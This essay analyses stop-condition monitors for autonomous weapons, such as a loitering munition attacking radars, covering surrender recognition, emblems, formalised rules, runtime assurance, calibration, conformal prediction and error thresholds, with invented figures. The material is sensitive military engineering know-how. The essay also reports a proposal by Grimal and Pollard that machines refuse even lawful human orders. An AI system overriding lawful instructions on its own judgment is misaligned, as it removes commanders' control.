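The loitering munition in the radar example fits this scheme poorly. It chooses which vehicle to attack, so no one has examined the surroundings beforehand and every emblem is unexpected. The bus is a different problem, because it carries no protective symbol and its passengers are not surrendering. Galliott and Scholz cite a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, so they clearly want weapons to abort in such cases. For that, their list of constraints would need an entry for ordinary civilian vehicles.

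MinAI is a concept, and the article reports no tests of a working version. Galliott and Scholz propose that states share its code and data to reduce costs and let others find weaknesses. They also note that adding MinAI to a weapon would require a new legal review because it changes how the weapon functions.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), go much further than either design. They want future machines to assess proportionality continuously and to refuse human orders, including lawful ones that stem from revenge or another human failing. Their proposal assumes machines with enough decision-making ability to count, on the face of it, as conscious, while engineers could attempt MinAI with far less capable machines.

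### Recognising surrender

Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that surrender will be much harder for machines to recognise than a tank or a radar, because it consists of intentions. A crew that surrenders intends to stop fighting and place itself in enemy hands, and to make this so clear to the enemy that missing it would be unreasonable. The gestures that convey these intentions vary between countries and types of unit.

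Some of these conventions are still easy to check. Sparrow writes that tank crews surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew goes on deck, and warships use flags and lights. Aircraft in combat with each other have no widely agreed signal, so a monitor would have nothing to detect. Infantry in towns or jungle are the hardest case. Sparrow thinks restricting autonomous weapons to particular kinds of warfare is the most promising solution, although it would rule out many uses. A truck-mounted radar has no turret to reverse, so the munition's condition has to rely on raised hands and white flags.

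How well the monitor must perform depends on the standard it is held to. Sparrow considers three without choosing among them: the actual performance of soldiers, who are sometimes negligent; the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort; and near-perfection, on the ground that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all. He argues that someone who justifies the rules of war by the suffering they prevent should accept the first, since a machine that matched real soldiers would not make matters worse.

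Sparrow also asks whether a weapon needs to recognise surrender at all. A heavyweight torpedo such as the American Mk 48 may run for as long as forty minutes at maximum range, and the ship it is chasing could surrender in that time. Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy, not a war crime, provided the person who fired had a legitimate target and saw no sign of surrender. He describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after release and chooses among a few targets already under observation. The radar munition dives for only 20 seconds, but it may search for half an hour first, and nobody has looked at the vehicle it picks. By Sparrow's criteria it is on a long leash, so the case for making it recognise surrender is stronger.

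A radio signal would remove much of the guesswork in recognising surrender. Sparrow considers an internationally agreed "surrender beacon", which seems plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles but not for every infantry soldier, let alone every militia. He objects that beacons solve the problem only if states stop recognising other ways of surrendering, which would be disastrous for troops whose beacon was lost or broken. That objection applies to a weapon that treats anyone without a beacon as a legitimate target. A monitor could instead treat the beacon as one more reason to stop, while still checking for raised hands.

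### Emblems that sensors can read

Painted emblems have a similar weakness. Hinck and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, point out that a conventional red cross shows up only in visible light, while many weapons also use infrared or radar. Their example is two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, which differ only in small attached emblems. They propose a "cross-frequency" emblem that combines passive markings with active signals, encrypted and authenticated to limit misuse. The rules already allow light signals, radio signals and radar beacons as markings, so a monitor that reacted to them would not need a new legal category.

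Buildings are easier to check by coordinates. A weapon that carries a list of hospital locations can compare positions instead of interpreting images, so it relies on a measurement rather than a proxy. This only works if the list reaches the weapon and the weapon acts on it. Hinck and colleagues cite attacks on medical facilities whose positions the parties had received, including the American airstrikes that destroyed a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. A list of locations also can't protect ambulances, because they move.

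The best-developed "digital emblem", described in the ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026), would mark digital assets, such as a hospital's computer systems, for protection from cyber operations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has a draft format for network-connected infrastructure. A second phase of the ICRC's project began in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). These emblems would not trip a munition's monitor, because a munition does not query a hospital's servers as it dives. However, *Digital Emblems*, by Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), defines the idea broadly, as a way for an asset to signal that it should receive protection, and that definition could extend to a vehicle with a transmitter.

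Even a legible emblem would not settle who is protected. Reed's *What Comes After Geneva?*, a soldier's account from Ukraine, explains that medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing protection. An infantryman who helps carry a stretcher does not gain medical protection, but the wounded person on it remains protected. Reed calls these distinctions "brutally difficult" to make through a narrow drone feed under time pressure. A stop condition based on emblems would miss an unmarked casualty on a stretcher.

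### Whether code can contain the law

Critics argue that applying the law requires an understanding of people that encoded rules cannot supply. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch told The Nation, in *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, that distinguishing a fighter from a surrendering soldier depends on gauging intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. In November 2026 Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, similarly said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that, judging by current technology, the weapons cannot understand contextual signals as a human does.

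The Economist reported in 2026 that experts consider it possible to encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons, but such proposals are "not on the table", according to quotations in The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*. Whether the experts are right depends on which part of the law they mean.

Programmers can encode exceptions and priorities. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) writes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, which combines facts, rules and a ranking that determines which rule prevails when two conflict. For the munition, "if the crew are surrendering, holding fire is obligatory" could outrank "if the vehicle matches the radar profile, a strike is permitted". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses an if–then–unless format with deadlines and fallbacks. It could express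 a rule requiring the munition to turn away within one second of detecting surrender, or else disarm the warhead.

The word "unless" needs care when a rule is formalised, as *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) explains with a care robot that opens the curtains unless the user is undressed. Some formalisations treat "unless" as an inclusive "or". "Continue unless a bus is near" then becomes "the munition continues or a bus is near", so a munition that continues when a bus is near still satisfies the rule. A second exception adds an ambiguity. If p stands for "the munition continues", q for "a bus is near" and r for "the permission has expired", the rule could mean p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). If a bus arrives while the permission is still valid, stopping satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The paper recommends replacing "unless" with if–then–else, which states what must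 happen in each case.

Expressing a rule in logic does not establish whether the facts it depends on are true. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another calls for defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. The rules are clear, but Docherty doubts that a machine can recognise hostile intent.

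*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would involve lawyers more closely. It proposes executable rules of engagement that a legal officer reviews. For some classes of engagement, several officers' separate legal checks would all have to allow force. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later publication and illustrates its mission plans with a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

Supporters of monitors do better to argue that a monitor only has to recognise some clear cases for stopping than to claim that code can contain the whole law. The monitor does not have to decide whether an attack is lawful, and a mistaken stop breaks no rule of humanitarian law. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) applies this argument to surrender. Nardacci, who founded an advocacy group called the Human Flag Association, notes that the law does not require soldiers to be infallible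 either, and asks whether designers left out a safeguard they could have built. Such a safeguard must also work within the time available, which for the radar munition means before second 27.

The critics' objection is strong against software that authorises attacks, including the collateral damage table in Arkin's governor, but much weaker against a monitor that can only stop them. A monitor that recognises raised hands but misses subtler signs still saves the crews who raise their hands, as long as nobody assumes that an attack is lawful because the monitor didn't stop it.

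That proviso matters because a monitor can change how people use the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that munitions without a monitor would strike ten surrendering crews in a campaign, and that a monitor would prevent three of those strikes, leaving seven. If the monitor reassured commanders enough to double the number of launches in similar conditions, the munitions would strike fourteen crews, four more than without the monitor.

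## Detecting a breach during an engagement

Once the munition has selected a vehicle, its monitor has to test the stop conditions repeatedly until the point of no return. The examples below assume ten checks a second. Little public data exists on monitors in weapons, so the measured results in this section come from research on aircraft, robots, spacecraft and radar images, and the calculations for the radar munition are illustrative.

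### One check, step by step

1. The sensors deliver new readings: an image from the camera, a position from the satellite receiver, acceleration and rotation from the inertial sensors, and the time.
2. Health checks establish whether the readings are usable. The software tests whether the image is new or a repeat of the last one, whether glare has blinded the lens, and whether the satellite position agrees with the inertial sensors. A disagreement can expose false satellite signals that the receiver's own error estimate doesn't reveal.
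3. The software turns the readings into estimates, such as the predicted impact point or the number of people near the vehicle, and attaches an uncertainty to each.
4. It compares the estimates with the stop conditions.
5. If a condition fails, a trip signal goes to the guidance system and the fuze, preferably by a route that bypasses the targeting software.

The uncertainty in step 3 can change the result. Suppose the predicted impact point lies 40 metres inside the boundary and the navigation error follows a bell curve. The chance that the true point lies outside is about 0.4 per cent if the standard deviation is 15 metres, and about 9 per cent if it is 30 metres. The acceptable chance depends on how much harm false stops and missed stops would cause.

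Step 4 takes almost no time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) timed monitors that checked mission rules in simulated medical-evacuation and logistics missions, and each check took microseconds. That figure excludes the time a model needs to produce its output, so in a munition most of the delay would probably come from interpreting the image. The paper also compared the monitor with a separate, existing program on the medical-evacuation rules, and both flagged the same six of 32 time points. Weapon designers could use the same kind of comparison to find programming errors in step 4, but it would not reveal a badly chosen condition.

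A monitor can also record what triggered a stop. The robot monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) logs the time, the action and the condition that failed, then rejects all further actions. If a weapon survives its stop, such a log would give investigators some evidence about false stops, which otherwise leave little trace.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

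Engineers call this general method runtime assurance. A separate mechanism monitors a running system and overrides it when necessary to keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

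The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, applies the idea to software that nobody can fully verify. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, verified one, which takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. In the munition, the complex part would be the target recogniser and the software that guides the dive, and the simple part would be a routine that steers towards empty ground. The safety guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, but not on how the complex part works, so engineers can update the recogniser without verifying the stop again.

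A monitor also has to trip early enough to prevent a breach. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule now from states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A car at distance d and speed v that can brake at rate a is safe only while v² ≤ 2ad. The munition's equivalent limit is its point of no return at second 27, when the three seconds left are just enough for it to turn clear. If the camera still has no clear view at second 26.5, waiting for a better image in effect allows the strike.

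Engineers can work out the safe states before launch, or the software can simulate the escape manoeuvre at every check. Calculating the states beforehand reduces onboard computation but usually excludes many safe ones. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre, so it is attractive for a manoeuvre as short as a three-second turn.

Each form of runtime assurance has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that safety filters, which continually adjust a controller's commands, can make the controller chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. A Simplex system lets the complex controller operate only within the region certified for its backup. The backup need not always be simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues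 (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. Their method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

All these examples concern motion, which engineers can model with equations, so Simplex works well for the munition's boundary and deadline. It works much less well for the conditions about buses, emblems and surrender, because a checker for those needs its own recogniser and is no longer simple.

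### Keeping the checker independent

If the checker shares parts with the system it checks, one fault can disable both. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, proved a version of this for self-driving cars. Their checker looks for obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distances by laser, and a geometric algorithm without machine learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the car's learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle, the checker brakes.

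Suppose that image-cleaning software feeds the munition's target recogniser, and that a fault in this software has corrupted the recogniser's output. A working checker that does not use the cleaned images catches the error every time. If the checker uses them too, the error gets through with probability f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the chance that a recogniser fault reaches the guidance and f₃ is the chance that the cleaning fault spreads to the checker. With invented values of 0.5 for f₁ and 0.2 for f₃, the chance that the error gets through rises from zero to 10 per cent.

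Running a second copy of the recogniser does not solve the problem, because learned components tend to share design faults. Two networks trained on the same pictures would probably mistake the same television van for a radar. The checker may use information from functions that neither feed the recogniser nor depend on it. Bansal and colleagues let their checker use the car's lane detection, so it brakes less often for obstacles in other lanes.

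The proof assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles do not approach, and neither is safe to assume in combat. In the simulated car, the learned system and the checker both use LiDAR data, so a LiDAR fault could cause both to fail. A small munition with a single camera has the same weakness for every condition that relies on images.

A second sensor would help most if it made a simpler check than the recogniser does. For example, a laser scanner could stop the dive whenever any object taller than two metres appeared within 90 metres of the radar. False stops would rise because lorries and tractors would also trigger it, but the stop would not depend on a neural network recognising a bus.

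### Confidence scores and unfamiliar images

A monitor that has to rely on a learned recogniser needs a way to detect when the recogniser's output is doubtful. The obvious measure is the confidence score, such as the 0.93 for the television van. Ordinary training does not ensure that this score is a probability, though people tend to read it as one. In a calibrated recogniser, for example, about 90 per cent of the identifications scored at 0.9 are correct.

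Engineers can improve calibration by testing the network on images held back from training and rescaling its output. A common method divides the raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the raw output for "radar" is 4 higher than the one for "van", the score for "radar" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 per cent. Dividing by 2 first lowers it to 88 per cent without changing which label scores highest. The correction is reliable only for images like those used to choose the constant.

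Another approach is to detect images unlike the training data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, a group from US Navy and Air Force research centres and a contractor, tested this on radar images of military vehicles. Their network reduces each image to 256 numbers. The detector uses these numbers to measure the distance between an image and its nearest training image, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The group set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of familiar images. They trained the network on simulated images with heavy artificial noise and examined four versions of it.

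| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of household objects, and pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |
| Simulated images without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector reliably flagged images unrelated to the task. On images of the right vehicles, a monitor using it would have made both kinds of error. The detector flagged many simulated images that the network classified correctly, and the counts for real images from similar angles imply that it failed to flag 44 to 77 per cent of those the network misclassified. Rainey and colleagues concluded that such a detector cannot substitute for a measure of accuracy.

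A recogniser can also go wrong because it has learned the surroundings instead of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It scored 96.8 per cent on the scenes used in training and 22.8 per cent on new ones. A network trained and tested with the vehicles blanked out still got 63.3 per cent right on familiar scenes, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent.

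Using more data or a larger model does not reliably fix this. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background in Shaya's tests and scored 16.8 per cent on new scenes. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, the ranking of detectors changed under new conditions, and larger versions were not consistently more robust. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They warn that such failures can be hard to detect because people can only partly inspect how the model reaches its result.

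Shaya's work suggests one check that does not rely on the network's own scores. In another experiment, the network was trained on 30 vehicle types from the test angle and on ten others only from an angle 45 degrees away. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the test images of those ten as one of the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident but reports only the labels, so the result does not show whether a confidence threshold would have caught them. If the viewing angle is known, a system can compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle. Shaya proposes passing images with a large gap between the two angles to an analyst. A munition with no link to an analyst could stop instead.

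### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses it to estimate the position and orientation of a spacecraft from a camera image. A vehicle recogniser that used it would return a set of possible vehicle types instead of a single type.

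1. Engineers collect n labelled images that they did not use for training. They give each a score, which is higher the worse the true label fits the network's output.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and an error rate of 10 per cent, it is the 900th smallest score.
3. For each new image, the software puts every label whose score does not exceed the threshold into the set.

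If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It follows that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

provided that no two scores are equal. In the example the probability lies between 90 and 90.1 per cent. The dive could continue if the set contained only "radar", and the munition would turn away if it contained "radar" and "television van". An empty set would mean that no label fits well enough, which is also a reason to stop. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns against reducing the set to one answer with a confidence value, because the method can then report very high confidence for an unfamiliar image.

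The guarantee applies to the average over all images. If vans made up 5 per cent of the calibration images, the sets could omit the right label for every van and still reach 90 per cent overall. In a town full of vans, the error rate would be far higher. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed on medical images when only the mix of classes changed.

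The method works well under matching conditions. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes that two detectors drew around runways in aerial images, in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They aimed for at least 70 per cent of the boxes to enclose the whole runway, and 74 to 77 per cent did. The researchers consider the detectors' ordinary confidence scores unreliable.

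Chenni and colleagues tested the effect of changed conditions by calibrating on synthetic images and testing on real photographs of a spacecraft mock-up in a laboratory. With a target of 90 per cent, the sets contained the true position and orientation in 80.4 per cent of images under diffuse light and 66.0 per cent under harsh direct light. With a target of 70 per cent, the figures fell to 10.4 and 1.5 per cent. Some failures produced an empty set, which a monitor could detect, but in up to 43.5 per cent of images the set looked normal and did not contain the true position and orientation.

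Recalibration largely fixed the problem. The group used image-translation software to make the synthetic calibration images resemble the real ones. The sets then met the 90 per cent target under both kinds of light, and undetected failures fell to at most 3.3 per cent. In two example images, though, the typical radius of the region around each tracked point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. With regions that wide, a munition would more often be unable to rule out a person inside the blast area, so it would stop more often. The method also needed real images of the new conditions, which a military may not have before its first strikes in an area.

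### Six hundred checks a minute

Even under familiar conditions, a low error rate per check can add up to a high one per engagement. Suppose the monitor trips falsely in 0.1 per cent of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trip in n checks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At ten checks a second, that chance is 45 per cent over one minute (600 checks). The radar engagement has about 270 checks before the point of no return, so its chance is 24 per cent. If four separate camera conditions each had that error rate, the chance would be 66 per cent.

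A persistence filter reduces false stops by requiring several trips in a row before the weapon stops. If errors are independent, the chance of k false trips in a row during n checks is roughly n × pᵏ, where p is the error rate per check. For 600 checks, requiring two in a row lowers the chance of a false stop from 45 per cent to 0.06 per cent, and requiring three lowers it to about one in 1.7 million. Requiring three delays a stop by at least 0.2 seconds, during which the diving munition covers 15 metres.

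The delay grows when a hazard is hard to recognise. If the monitor detects a partly hidden person in half of its checks, it needs an average of 14 checks to get three detections in a row, compared with two checks to get one. Requiring three detections in any five consecutive checks is a useful compromise. The monitor would then detect the person within the first five checks half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the three detections had to be in a row. The chance of a false stop in a minute would be about one in 280,000.

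These very low figures hold only if errors are independent, and errors on successive images of the same scene seldom are. A shadow that resembles a person in one image will usually still resemble one a tenth of a second later. Suppose the monitor still errs in 0.1 per cent of checks, but its errors come in one-second bursts of ten consecutive checks.

| Trips required in a row | False stop within a minute, independent errors | False stop within a minute, one-second bursts | Least added delay |
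|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 6% | None |
| 2 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in 1.7 million | 6% | 0.2 seconds |
| 11 | Practically zero | Close to zero | 1 second |

Without a filter, errors that come in bursts cause fewer false stops than scattered errors, because the same number of errors falls into fewer episodes. But a filter can prevent these stops only if it lasts longer than the burst. Making the filter a second longer would mean that a bus had to appear by second 25 instead of second 26 for the stop to work.

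Missed detections cluster in the same way. If the recogniser cannot identify a bus from a particular angle, it may miss the bus in every image of the dive, and checking more often will not help. Correlation between images also undermines conformal prediction, whose guarantee assumes that the order of the images carries no information. Chenni and colleagues leave image sequences to future work for this reason. Designers therefore need to measure false trips over whole recorded flights instead of multiplying an error rate from single images.

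### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, freeze or lose its sensors in mid-dive. The standard protection against a crash or freeze is a watchdog timer, a separate counter that runs down unless the monitor keeps resetting it. If the watchdog allows 0.3 seconds between resets, a frozen monitor goes unnoticed for at most 0.3 seconds, or about 22 metres of the dive. The monitor should send the reset only after completing a full check, because a background routine that sends it automatically can keep running after the checks have stopped. A watchdog also cannot detect wrong results, since a monitor that reports "no bus" ten times a second while a bus is in view will still reset it on time.

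Loss of sensor data needs a different rule, since the monitor may be working but have no data to check. One missing image hardly matters, because the software can rely on the previous one for a few tenths of a second. After that, it is unknown whether the conditions about people and emblems are still met. The munition can still check its deadline, and its position if navigation works, so the designers have to decide whether it may continue on those checks alone.

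The same choice arises whenever the monitor goes silent. In one design, the attack continues unless the monitor sends a stop signal, so a broken wire has the same effect as finding no breach. In the other, the monitor must keep renewing a permission that expires after a fraction of a second, and the attack ends if the renewals stop. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a similar approach for lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon continuously generates a coded key for its particular target, and errors or faults in the key prevent an attack.

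A weapon that stops whenever its monitor goes silent will usually halt more lawful attacks than unlawful ones. Suppose the monitor fails and goes silent in one engagement in 1,000, and 20 engagements in 1,000 ought to be stopped. In 50,000 engagements, the monitor fails 50 times, and on average one of those 50 engagements ought to be stopped. Stopping all 50 would therefore cause 49 false stops to avoid one missed stop.

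That calculation assumes that monitor failures are unrelated to danger on the ground, but smoke can blind the camera and hide people at the same time. If half of the engagements in which the monitor goes blind ought to stop, stopping them all causes only one false stop for each missed stop it prevents. The enemy can also exploit a rule of stopping whenever the monitor goes blind, by dazzling the camera or laying smoke to protect a radar.

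The better default when the monitor sends no signal depends on the weapon. If a ship's gun is firing at an incoming missile and stops because a sensor failed, the ship could be lost. An operator is also there to intervene, so letting the gun keep firing is defensible. The radar munition has no one to intervene after it loses its link, and without a working monitor it cannot confirm that it is still within its commander's limits, so stopping fits the American directive better.

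A stop triggered by loss of the monitor's signal also has to work without the monitor. A fuze that stays armed only while it receives a continuous signal will disarm if the monitor loses power. Steering away from a crowd is harder, because it requires working guidance and a direction already identified as clear.

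## Choosing the threshold between false stops and missed stops

Even a working monitor can rarely identify a person with certainty. A shape beside the radar may look somewhat like a person, and the designers have to decide how close the resemblance must be for the weapon to stop the attack. Lowering this threshold prevents more unlawful attacks but also stops more lawful ones. Manufacturers do not seem to publish error rates for the monitors in their weapons, so the figures for the radar munition below are invented.

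### Scores and the error curve

Suppose the monitor reduces its observations of an engagement to one score, which rises with the evidence for stopping. Engagements that ought to stop usually score higher than those that ought to continue, but the two groups overlap. A bus half hidden by trees may produce a low score, and an odd shadow may produce a high one. Signal detection theory describes each group by its own distribution of scores.

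Let the scores of lawful engagements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the scores of engagements that ought to stop follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 3.29. If the weapon stops whenever the score exceeds a threshold t, then

false-stop rate = 1 − Φ(t)
missed-stop rate = Φ(t − 3.29)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

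| Threshold | Lawful engagements stopped | Necessary stops missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 1.1% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 17% |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 39% |

The monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of necessary stops it catches against its false-stop rate for every possible threshold. A manufacturer who quotes a single error rate gives only one coordinate of one point on that curve.

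Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along the curve. To reduce both errors, designers need better evidence, for example from a sharper camera or a second sensor. If better evidence widened the gap between the two means from 3.29 to 4, a threshold of 2 would cut both error rates to 2.3 per cent. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements*, describe the same trade-off in missile defence, where engineers balance false alarms against "leakage", the failure to detect a target. A stronger signal relative to the noise reduces leakage there too.

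### The expected-cost rule

One way to choose a point on the curve is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the engagement ought to stop. If the weapon stops, it makes a false stop with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. If it continues, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, stopping is cheaper when

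(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a false one, the weapon should stop when the probability that the attack is unlawful exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. It should therefore break off an attack that is 97 per cent likely to be lawful. The threshold rises to 9 per cent if a missed stop is 10 times as bad, and to 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

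The rule needs a probability, but the monitor produces a score. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

odds of a breach after the reading = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among engagements that ought to stop than among lawful ones. The odds before the reading come from the base rate, the share of all engagements that ought to stop. The same score can therefore justify a stop in a town but not in a desert, where the base rate is lower.

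### One thousand engagements

Suppose 20 of 1,000 engagements become unlawful after they begin, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the rest. These rates are for whole engagements, since errors accumulate over repeated checks. The monitor stops 19 of the 20 unlawful engagements and misses one. It also stops 49 of the 980 lawful ones, so 49 of its 68 stops are false.

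Only 28 per cent of this monitor's stops are correct, although its error rates of 5 per cent might suggest 95 per cent. Lawful engagements are 49 times as common as unlawful ones here, so the 5 per cent of lawful engagements that it stops outnumber the 95 per cent of unlawful ones that it stops.

The monitor is still well worth having if a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a false one. If a false stop counts as one unit of harm, the monitor's 49 false stops and one missed stop total 99 units, compared with 1,000 units for the 20 missed stops without a monitor. Its threshold of 1.645 is almost exactly right, because the expected-cost rule gives 1.64 for this base rate and a ratio of 50.

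With other base rates, that threshold no longer suits.

| Engagements per 1,000 that ought to stop | False stops at 1.645 | Missed stops at 1.645 | Share of stops that are false | Best threshold | False stops at best threshold | Missed stops at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.1 | 96% | 2.34 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 49 | 1 | 72% | 1.64 | 50 | 1 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 17% | 0.88 | 152 | 1.6 |

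If a unit moves the munition from the middle row's conditions to the bottom row's without changing the threshold, the monitor misses ten necessary stops instead of about two. Moving it to the top row's conditions instead wastes about 40 lawful attacks. At this cost ratio, a monitor with its threshold left at 1.645 does more harm than no monitor if fewer than about one engagement in 950 should be stopped.

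Base rates are hard to know in war. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. A strike that kills civilians may still be lawful, so one in five is not the rate of unlawful attacks. But planners who took their base rate from official figures could have been badly wrong.

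### Capping missed stops

The Neyman–Pearson method needs neither a base rate nor a cost ratio. Designers set a maximum for the more serious error and then make the other as rare as possible. For the invented monitor, with 20 engagements in 1,000 that ought to stop, a cap on missed stops has these effects:

| Cap on missed stops | False stops per 1,000 engagements | Cost ratio that would give the same threshold |
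|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 49 |
| 1% | 164 | about 460 |
| 0.1% | 412 | about 5,700 |

The cap is easy to state and to test, which suits a government that has to approve a weapon. But by choosing a cap of 1 per cent, the government treats a missed stop as about 460 times as bad as a false one, even if nobody discusses that ratio. Where only 2 engagements in 1,000 ought to stop, the same cap corresponds to a ratio of about 4,700. Tightening the cap from 5 to 1 per cent adds 115 false stops and prevents, on average, less than one missed stop.

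A legal presumption instead sets what the attacker must assume when the evidence is unclear, without reference to costs or error rates. How strict it is depends on how much doubt triggers it.

### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must also presume that houses, schools, places of worship and other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are not being used for military action.

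Neither article quite fits the radar munition. The doubt about the television van is over what the vehicle is, whereas Article 52(3) deals with doubt about how someone is using a civilian object. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can bar attacks on other objects too. The bus falls under proportionality rather than either article, because it is not the target and nobody doubts that it is civilian.

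The states that drafted the Protocol did not settle how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss describe two amendments that the delegates rejected. Australia wanted the presumption to last until someone established the person's status. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. States have since adopted different standards, which Sari has collected.

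| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information first |
| France and Spain | The attacker has "reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" remains |
| United States | The attacker honestly believes in good faith that the target is lawful, on more than speculation |

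Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a number. Under it, an attack may continue until the probability of a wrong target reaches 50 per cent, which is the right threshold if a false stop and a missed stop are equally bad. If a missed stop is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent.

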